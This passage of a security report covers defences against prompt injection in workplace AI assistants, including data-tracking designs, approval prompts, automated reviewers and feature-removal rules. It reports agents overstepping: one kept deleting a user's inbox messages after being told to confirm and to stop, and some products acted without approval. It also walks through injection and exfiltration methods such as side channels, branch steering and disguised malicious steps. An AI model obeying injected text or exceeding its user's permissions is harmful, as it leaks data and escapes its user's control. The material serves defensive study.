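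The design has two further gaps. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper demonstrates side channels, which are leaks through the assistant's visible behaviour rather than through the data it sends. For example, if a program opens a public web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can learn the number of unpaid invoices by counting the visits. An attacker may also be able to trigger an error that stops a program only when some private fact is true, and then watch whether the next step happens. The CaMeL paper also explicitly excludes attacks whose only result is misleading text, so the design would not prevent the false invoice item in the mail summary.

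### FIDES and the price of looking

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built FIDES, which tracks data in a similar way but plans one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything derived from two sources is readable only by people who may read both. If Ann, Ben and Cara can open one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev can open another, only Ben and Cara can receive a summary of the two:

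{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Code then enforces two rules. The first permits an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second permits sending data only to people who are allowed to read it. A company can apply the first rule to only some parts of an action. For instance, it might require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source but let the text come from a web search.

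Under that version of the rule, FIDES would block the employee's request even if Bob's message were genuine, because the address comes from the body of an email. Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so software could treat it as trusted. The employee could then avoid the block by asking the assistant to send the file to the address Bob wrote from, provided the software finds Bob in the employee's contacts rather than accepting any sender who uses his name.

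CaMeL never shows tool results to the privileged model, but the planner in FIDES can choose to look at hidden content. Once it does, the code treats its decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that require trust. A less restrictive option is available when the planner needs only a small fact. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar event, it can have a quarantined model check the mail for a meeting request and return only yes or no. A company might let the planner act on that answer, since a yes or no can't carry new instructions. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but could not make the planner send a payment or delete something.

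### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended assistant, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded.

FIDES lost more in its own tests with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

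| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Rules added to an ordinary assistant | FIDES with the same rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack that broke them, with or without the rest of FIDES. An ordinary assistant completes far fewer tasks under these rules, because the first email it reads makes everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES recovers some of those tasks by hiding untrusted text from the planner. It did worse on travel tasks, mainly because GPT-4o worked poorly with hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

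Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons overstate the drawbacks of these designs. Many products ask the user to approve any action with consequences, whereas an assistant that tracks data needs to ask only when a call would break a rule. With o3-mini, an assistant that asked every time completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without an approval, while FIDES, which tracks data, completed 50.1%. Telling the planner the rules, so that it could avoid breaking them, raised the figure to 59.1%. Tracking data could therefore make the assistant more convenient for the users of a company that already requires approvals.

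### An attacker who knows the rules

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed attacks, as they had earlier with defences inside it. Narisetty's team tested Progent, a defence outside the model, against an attack adapted to it.

Progent checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them in response to what the tools return. The adapted attack targeted the model that writes the rules by describing the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the assistant and to write the rules, and ran each condition three times.

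| Setting | Attack success without Progent | With Progent, fixed attack | With Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office suite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better than the fixed one on average, but it may have been a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the assistant less likely to follow the injected instructions. The office suite adds nothing to the comparison, because this model did not follow the injections there even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the assistant made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

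Ma and colleagues provide some independent support. They used an automated attacker to test five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Adapting the attacks made them more successful against every defence except Progent.

Neither study establishes how well these designs would withstand a strong attacker. Narisetty and colleagues name the next test, an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. For example, if the mail assistant may write to any colleague, an attacker could have it ask someone in accounts to change a supplier's bank details. The code that checks recipients would allow the message because it is addressed to a colleague.

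### Assistants that operate a screen

Some assistants work through the same windows and buttons as a person. A rule can check a call to send mail because the call includes the recipient, but a click on the screen could open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the cursor. The planner also seems to need to see the screen to choose its next step, and the screen may show an attacker's text.

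In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner has no access to the screen. It writes the whole program in advance, with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model with access to the screen then identifies which situation applies and where to click. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

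Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They counted a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen on the same 109 tasks, the first attempt succeeded only 28% of the time.

The design stops an attacker from adding steps, but not from misleading the model that looks at the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the assistant clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each target, but attackers got past both checks.

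*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to let the planner see most of the screen. A browser extension covers reviews, advertisements and other outside content with labelled blanks. Before each action, the planner looks at the masked page and writes a small program for that action alone.

Suppose a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description. The program fixes the action (typing) and the target (the description field). Another model finds that field on the masked page before the software inserts the review. If the review contains an instruction to paste it into the title instead, the software types that instruction into the description with the rest of the review.

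Planning one step at a time let Secure-CUA complete far more tasks than the version of CaMeL for screens. On 400 web tasks, with three current models and five runs each, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% on average, compared with 13.17% for CaMeL and 55.12% for an unprotected assistant. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected assistant, and with Claude Opus 5 its completion rate was up to 13.4 percentage points lower on some sites.

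These runs measured usefulness without any attack. The evidence for Secure-CUA's security is a proof that assumes the software labels all outside content correctly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labelling rules for each site by hand. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) explains that mistakes are easy to make. A web page can attach an element to a different parent in the text description that assistants use to read the screen, so permission for one part of a page may extend to content from somewhere else. A company could probably maintain such labels for its own mail program, but is unlikely to manage it for every site its employees visit.

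### When the content has to decide

All of these designs work best when the user's request determines which steps to take. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the assistant had to see the content before choosing its actions in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and more than 40% of banking and Slack tasks. Many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks were of this kind: the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules correctly blocked the payment.

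The 5% figure for office tasks is probably too low for the mail assistant, because its users often make vaguer requests than those in the benchmark. If a user asks it to deal with whatever came in overnight, the assistant has to let strangers' emails influence its actions, which the rules exist to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences outside the model.

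One partial solution is to have a quarantined model sort each email into one of a few categories, each with a fixed action. For the overnight mail, the actions might be filing the message, drafting a reply for the employee to read, or adding it to a task list. A stranger's email could then trigger any of these three actions, but no others. The company should therefore allow only actions it would accept an attacker triggering, so forwarding mail to outsiders shouldn't be on the list.

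Another option is to let the employee vouch for the content. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains ten tasks. The employee can approve each action separately or endorse the whole email once, after which the software treats it as trusted. Endorsing the email means nine fewer interruptions, but if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the employee misses it, the assistant will carry that out too.

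Summaries are a harder case because the harm is in the text itself, and there may be no tool call to block. The company can limit the effect of any one email by having a separate model summarise each message and using ordinary code to list the results, each beside the sender's address. A malicious invoice could then no longer alter the summaries of other messages, but it could still put false payment details in its own.

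## Asking the user to approve actions

When a company can't write a rule in advance for which emails should go out, it can keep the sending tool and have the assistant ask the employee before sending. This is the most common compromise, and Meta's Agents Rule of Two also relies on human approval for some assistants. Approval protects the company only if employees can tell a hijacked request from an ordinary one and read requests closely enough to notice the difference.

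The code that carries out tool calls has to include the pause for the user's approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A setting can also do less than its name suggests. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial assistants in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. Vendors change these products often, so a company should test each action itself.

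### What the prompt has to show

If the model writes the description in an approval prompt, an attacker who has hijacked the model controls what the employee reads. The prompt might read "Send the requested document to the auditor" when the tool call would send a confidential contract to the attacker. The code should therefore copy the address, text and attachments from the tool call into the prompt, and require new approval if any of them change after the employee approves.

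Users may approve a harmful action even when the request shows accurate details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the assistant then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right because the harmful step, copying the rows into the file, happened before the request.

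Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
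| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction and stated in plain words that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Separate software had tracked the file's origin, so the statement did not depend on the assistant's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Rearranging them prevented only ten more harmful approvals out of 120, which could be chance. When the violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

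People also need to be able to check a warning quickly. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised. Of the participants who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. An alert that interrupted the work raised the share who noticed from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task where the assistant leaked information in a reply and deleted the evidence. Li and colleagues think the alert helped less with email because checking whether an email is authentic takes more effort than seeing that a letter is bad, and few people will do it. Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was safe.

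### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest controlled study of approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with its coding assistant, Claude Code, in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous.

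Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, so a hurried person adds very little as a second check on a reviewer like auto mode.

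Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this, though some of it is weaker evidence than it seems. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful user might approve more than 97%, and people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security. Stronger evidence of a problem is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 user reports about agents that work with files, gives a likely reason. In 80 of the reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect on the files.

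The study has limits. The testers were not risking their own files, so they had little reason to be careful. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, a week before making auto mode the default on most plans. The testers were typical of people who click through prompts, so the result is weak evidence about someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that for a user who reviews each action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

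People did much better in two other tests. Yan had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game whose players knew that some commands were attacks. The players caught about two-thirds of the attacks. The attack they missed most often ran a script with an ordinary name. Nearly 65% of players approved it, although a log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

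Harmful requests made up more than a third of what people saw in both of these tests, and half in the one by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request per session. The tests differ in other ways too, but people probably check requests more carefully when they expect some to be harmful. Real attacks on the mail assistant would be rare, so its users are likely to behave more like Anthropic's testers.

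### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second language model. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without review.
2. The software scans whatever a tool returns for signs of an injection, and adds a warning for the assistant if it finds any.
3. Before a riskier action, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The software removes everything else, including the assistant's explanations and the content it has read.
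4. The reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the second answer is also to block, the assistant gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

The third step is meant to stop a hijacked assistant from persuading the reviewer to approve something, and to keep an attacker's text from reaching the reviewer directly. The reviewer doesn't need to read a malicious web page to see that the user never asked to send passwords to an unknown server.

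In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for instance, doesn't authorise deleting its history. A mail assistant would have the same difficulty judging which actions "deal with the supplier mail" authorises.

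Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then attacked auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making its changes. The attacks that Apollo had kept back are a better test. Among these, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

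Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists open questions for designers of such reviewers, including what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days.

The evidence favours auto mode over users approving actions in a hurry, but its reviewer is a model and can make mistakes. Willison (2026) agreed that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for terminal sessions on every plan, with a warning that it "does not guarantee safety". The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These results all come from coding, so a company that wants a similar reviewer for its mail assistant would have to write and test rules for mail.

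### Asking rarely

If attention falls with every prompt, asking more often can make an assistant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this conclusion on a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not on an experiment with people. An attacker could also exploit this effect by having a hijacked mail assistant request nine trivial approvals before it asks to send the contract. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

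Approval prompts also take time. In Hossain and colleagues' test, people took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt. At that rate, an employee who gets 20 prompts a day (an illustrative number) would spend 11 minutes on them. Few employees would keep that up for long, but most could manage two such prompts a day.

The company should therefore ask the user to approve only whole plans or irreversible steps, and have code display the real recipient and content. Code should allow or block everything else without asking. The assistant has to write the plan before it reads any untrusted content, as in the plan-then-execute pattern.

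Letting employees choose their own rules is unlikely to achieve this. Yan had another 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant later asked about actions that went beyond the user's request, these participants approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on every action.

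For the mail assistant, the rules for sending could look like this (an illustrative design):

| Email the assistant wants to send | What the code does |
|---|---|
| A reply to colleagues already in the conversation, without attachments | Sends it, labelled as written by the assistant |
| Any message to someone outside the company | Saves a draft for the employee to read and send |
| A message to an outsider with a file that outsiders may see | Saves a draft and shows where the file came from |
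| A message to an outsider with a confidential file | Blocks it |

Drafts are a good place to ask for approval because people are used to reading an email before they send it. The code can show the full address beside the draft, along with whether the employee has ever written to it and the employee's original request. An employee who asked the assistant to deal with supplier mail would then see that it is about to send a document to a stranger. The employee might still believe the story about an auditor, which is why the rule in the last row doesn't leave the decision to them.

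The first row has a label because a hijacked assistant could still ask a colleague in accounts to change a supplier's bank details. The colleague should confirm such a change by phone.

User approval can't prevent every attack. An image in an answer loads before the assistant can ask the user about it. A false invoice item in a summary misleads the same person who would approve the payment.

### When approval only shifts the blame

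If a contract leaks after an employee clicks "Send", the company's records will show that the employee approved it. That is fair only if the employee had a realistic chance of noticing the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and anticipating its possible consequences. Asking employees whether they feel in control won't show whether they had that chance, because Yan's participants reported high control under every design, including the one that blocked the least.

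To measure this instead, the company could occasionally place a harmless imitation of an attack among the real drafts, as Anthropic did with its commands, and count how many employees refuse to send it. Suppose attackers hijack ten assistants, and each asks before sending a document. About nine of the documents go out if employees refuse as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and two or three if they refuse as often as the volunteers with the fullest prompt.

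The company can count on approval to reduce the damage in the second case, but in the first it mostly provides someone to blame. If even one leaked document would be unacceptable, neither rate is good enough, and the code should block the email whatever the employee clicks.

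## Choosing between removing, limiting and hardening a feature

The mail assistant can display images, write to people the employee has never contacted, summarise an inbox and keep notes. If the company treated all these features alike, it would either remove some it could have kept or keep some it can't protect. It should decide on each feature separately, starting with what it can learn from the code and leaving guesses about attackers until later.

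### Six questions, in order

1. Does the feature complete a path from untrusted content to serious harm? If no path depends on it, the company can keep it. To judge the harm, the company can follow the NCSC and imagine an attacker with direct access to the assistant's tools.
2. Can code block the path at an acceptable cost? If so, the company should limit the feature and stop here. The cost includes legitimate work that the rule blocks by mistake and the effort of keeping the rule up to date.
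3. Is the harm reversible and bounded? An employee can move a misfiled email back, but nobody can recall a leaked contract. Code can sometimes set the bound, for example by letting the assistant send at most five messages an hour. If one success could do permanent damage with no upper limit, hardening isn't enough and the company should remove the feature.
4. How often will attackers try? This depends on how easily a stranger's text reaches the assistant and what a success is worth to the stranger.
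5. How much do users lose without the feature? The company should compare it with the best substitute, such as a draft that the employee sends.
6. Has this kind of flaw recurred? If vendors keep fixing the same kind of leak, the next fix probably won't be the last.

Attack frequency is the hardest of these to estimate. At a security conference in June 2026, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu argued that indirect injection is hard to automate because someone has to plant each malicious website or email by hand (Gartner, 2026). This is a reason to expect fewer attempts against an assistant that reads only internal files, but a weak one for a mail assistant, since an attacker only has to send an email to plant the text. Attackers can also automate the wording. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a test in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the text on a web page to make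 a browser's assistant carry data from one site to another.

Removing only the dangerous part of a feature sometimes takes very little away from users. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported a leak in Notion's assistant, whose search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. Hidden text in a document could make the assistant put a client list into an address and submit it as a search. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, suggested that Notion stop accepting addresses in that tool as a short-term fix. Users would still have been able to search the web.

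Image display has the clearest record of repeated data leaks. Researchers used it to leak data from ChatGPT in April 2023, and Willison called the technique "an old classic" when someone reported it in Google's Antigravity in November 2025. Google had marked the report as intended behaviour. Microsoft's Copilot has also leaked data repeatedly. A company that buys an assistant with such a record should ask for a way to switch the feature off.

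### Cutting one part of the trifecta

The simplest existing rule is to remove at least one part of the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. Willison, in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* (2025), calls this the only reliable way to prevent attacks that exploit the combination, and considers the outbound channel generally the easiest part to remove.

The rule is harder to apply to a single feature. The mail assistant has four outbound channels, and removing images closes only one. This would stop attacks that depend on images, but the assistant would still have the full trifecta. To satisfy the rule, the company would have to close or restrict all four channels.

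Sometimes a single tool has all three parts. In 2025, researchers attacked a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. According to Willison, the connector could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code and publish changes. A company could only have disconnected the whole tool, so to keep using it, the company would have needed a limit inside the connector, such as a session that can open either public or private projects but not both.

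The rule also covers only leaks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a different kind of attack on Atlas, its browser with a built-in assistant. A language model that OpenAI had trained to search for new attacks put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Blocking every way to send data out of the company would not have helped, because the attacker received no data.

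### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers actions as well as leaks. Until research allows models to detect and refuse injections reliably, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

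Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a calendar. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the assistant must be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta gives three ways for its hypothetical Email-Bot to comply. The bot can process mail only from trustworthy senders (BC), run without real data (AC), or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). The second option is useless for a company's mail assistant, which needs access to real mail to summarize it.

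Accepting only trusted senders gives limited protection, because a colleague or a colleague's hijacked assistant may forward a stranger's email. For the BC design to work, software has to track who wrote each piece of text, as Meta proposes for an internal coding assistant, and not just check the sender's name. The AB design has a similar gap, because the chief executive who received the resignation letter would be on any list of trusted recipients.

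A rule that counts properties within a single session can miss attacks that use memory. Suppose the assistant reads a malicious web page in a session without private data and saves a note. A later session loads the note, opens confidential files and sends mail. Each session looks acceptable if the company counts memory as trusted, but together they give the attacker all three properties. A session that loads notes from untrusted content therefore has property A from the start.

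Meta allows an assistant's capabilities to change in some ways during a session. An assistant could begin with web access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the text from the web stays in the model's input. If the software later restored communication, an instruction in that text could make the assistant send out what it had read from the internal systems.

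Willison objected to a diagram that marked untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as "safe". An assistant without access to private data can still do harm, for example by editing a public price list. Meta warns that complying with the rule isn't enough on its own and doesn't replace principles such as least privilege.

The exception for supervision is the weakest part of Meta's guidance. It would permit the current mail assistant if employees approved each email. Meta mentions the danger of users blindly confirming warnings but doesn't say how reliable a reviewer must be, so a company could claim to have supervision even if its reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. A company should apply the exception only after measuring how many simulated attacks its reviewers stop.

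### OpenAI's test for disabling a feature

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) explains that Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely when OpenAI can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". When it can provide them, OpenAI keeps a limited version of the feature. For example, ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode can still read web pages, but only from stored copies, so no request leaves OpenAI's network.

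This is the most useful of the three rules for judging a single feature, because it is based on what code can guarantee and allows a limited version of the feature. Under this rule, the mail assistant could not load outside images but could load images stored on the company's own server, provided that doing so sends nothing to an outsider.

OpenAI does not apply the test to everyone. It says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users do not need it. It has since made the mode available on personal accounts. Other users keep the features, some of which carry an "Elevated Risk" label until OpenAI decides that its safeguards have improved enough. Even in Lockdown Mode, administrators can choose which connected apps and actions to allow, because some important work depends on those apps and their value can outweigh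 the lack of a guarantee.

Willison liked the mode but pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

The test covers only data safety, so plain-text inbox summaries would pass even though they could include a false invoice item. The company should ask for a guarantee against the specific harm each path could lead to. For payments, the payment system can provide that guarantee by requiring a second person to confirm every change of account.

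### Putting a price on the remaining risk

When no rule blocks a path completely, the company can compare the expected loss with the feature's value. Suppose that 125 injected messages reach the mail assistant in a year, 1% of them succeed and each success costs $200,000 (all the amounts here are illustrative). The expected loss is

125 × 0.01 × $200,000 = $250,000 a year.

If better hardening reduces the success rate to 0.1%, the loss falls to $25,000.

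Suppose each of the 10,000 employees has the assistant email one new person a month, for a total of 120,000 emails a year. Writing such an email without the assistant takes two minutes longer, so removing the feature would add 4,000 hours of work a year. At $60 an hour, that costs $240,000.

The company could also have the assistant save drafts for employees to review. Careful reading might take 33 seconds per draft, as in Hossain and colleagues' test of the fullest approval prompt, and would cost $66,000 a year in employees' time. People in that test still approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If employees click through in five seconds instead, their time costs only $10,000 a year, but perhaps 86.4% of attacks get past them, as with Anthropic's testers. The table adds the expected loss to the cost of employees' time.

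| Option | Yearly cost at a 1% success rate | Yearly cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends automatically | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Employees read every draft carefully | $126,500 | $72,050 |
| Employees click through the drafts | $226,000 | $31,600 |
| Employees write these emails themselves | $240,000 | $240,000 |

Careful reading is clearly the cheapest option at a 1% success rate, and automatic sending is the cheapest at 0.1%. The two cost the same at about 0.35%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, the company would need about 860 independent attempts with no successes. Even Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts rule out only rates above 0.42%, so the choice can depend on a difference that few companies have tested enough to detect.

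Published rates vary far more than that. Anthropic reports that, in the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer. Attacks on the newest Claude models without safeguards succeeded 0.09% of the time. With 125 messages a year and a loss of $200,000 per successful attack, those rates correspond to annual losses of about $4.8 million, $1.5 million and $22,500. The rates come from coding assistants, so the company can't use them as estimates for its mail assistant, but they show how much the choice of model and reviewer might matter.

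### Where the average misleads

The calculation treats the number of messages and the success rate as fixed, but a determined attacker changes both. Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks reached a 96% success rate against one hardened model. At that rate, the same 125 messages would cost $24 million. Even if the attacker learns nothing and the rate stays at 1%, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 72% chance that at least one of the 125 succeeds.

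Failures can also happen at the same time, since every employee uses the same model. Suppose that all 125 messages succeed in one year out of a hundred and none succeed in the other 99. The expected loss is still $250,000 a year, but the company loses $25 million in the bad year. If the company can't survive that loss, the expected loss is a poor basis for its decision.

A single success may cost far more than the usual $200,000. Suppose that one success in a thousand exposes every customer's records and costs $500 million. With 1.25 successes a year, this adds

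1.25 × 0.001 × $500,000,000 = $625,000 a year,

which is more than twice the original estimate. The company would need about 800 years of its own records to observe a thousand successes, so it can't estimate that proportion from experience. Some of the damage would also fall on the customers, and it doesn't appear in the company's accounts unless someone adds it.

The calculation is useful only after the company has used code to cap the possible harm. If the assistant can never attach a confidential file and can send only a few messages an hour, the average is some guide to the harm in a typical bad year. Without those limits, the company would be multiplying two guesses and ignoring the worst outcome.

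### Is stopping 99% of attacks good enough?

Willison argues that no failure rate is acceptable for this kind of attack. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote in September 2025, because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. He had earlier made the same complaint about products that advertise stopping 95% of attacks.

Willison was replying to an article in The Economist that month, which compared AI developers with Victorian engineers. In the passages he quotes, the engineers couldn't trust the quality of their iron, so they made their structures stronger than necessary. AI-security firms, by contrast, often act as if more training data and cleverer instructions will fix each problem for good. The Economist recommended tolerances and redundancy instead. Willison mostly agreed with this approach for building software on unreliable models, but not for securing it.

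The comparison with bridges is flawed because attackers, unlike weak iron, search for the least protected part of a system. Redundancy also helps less when one disguised email can get past several filters. But The Economist's criticism of endless patching is sound, and a strict cap on what the assistant may send also provides a safety margin without adding more filters.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams against people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that deterministic guarantees are hard to give. It therefore uses layers of defense to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. Its automated attacker can try each idea for an attack in a simulation and read the assistant's private reasoning, an advantage outsiders don't have. OpenAI trains the assistant on the successful attacks and had already sent one such update to all Atlas users. This should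 stop many attacks before criminals find them, though OpenAI gave no success rates before and after the update.

Anthropic's evidence is stronger because it includes measurements. Codex's automatic reviewer prevented more than two-thirds of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, so an imperfect layer can still be worth having. Anthropic also has a category of actions that its own reviewer should never approve, including sending secrets to outsiders, but the reviewer has to recognise that an action belongs in that category.

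The two sides differ less in practice than in their stated positions. OpenAI added Lockdown Mode two months after defending continual hardening. Willison gets "enormous value" from coding assistants with few restrictions, but advises their users to make sure any exposed passwords and keys belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. These precautions limit the damage when an attack succeeds, as some will.

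The Economist's approach suits harms that the company can limit and repair, such as a misfiled email. Willison's standard is right for a confidential contract or a customer database, where even one successful attack may be unacceptable. In those cases, a company should keep working on the design even if it stops 99% of attacks and compares well with a competitor's.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

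In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to remove an entire type of product: AI browsers, such as Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, whose assistants can read open pages and act on websites where the user has logged in. Xu and two colleagues at Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*.

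Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner was worried about more than injection. AI browsers might also send company data to outside AI services, give passwords to phishing sites or book the wrong flights, and employees might use them to complete their security training. Better resistance to injection would fix few of these problems, and Gartner expected that cautious organisations might need to block the browsers for longer.

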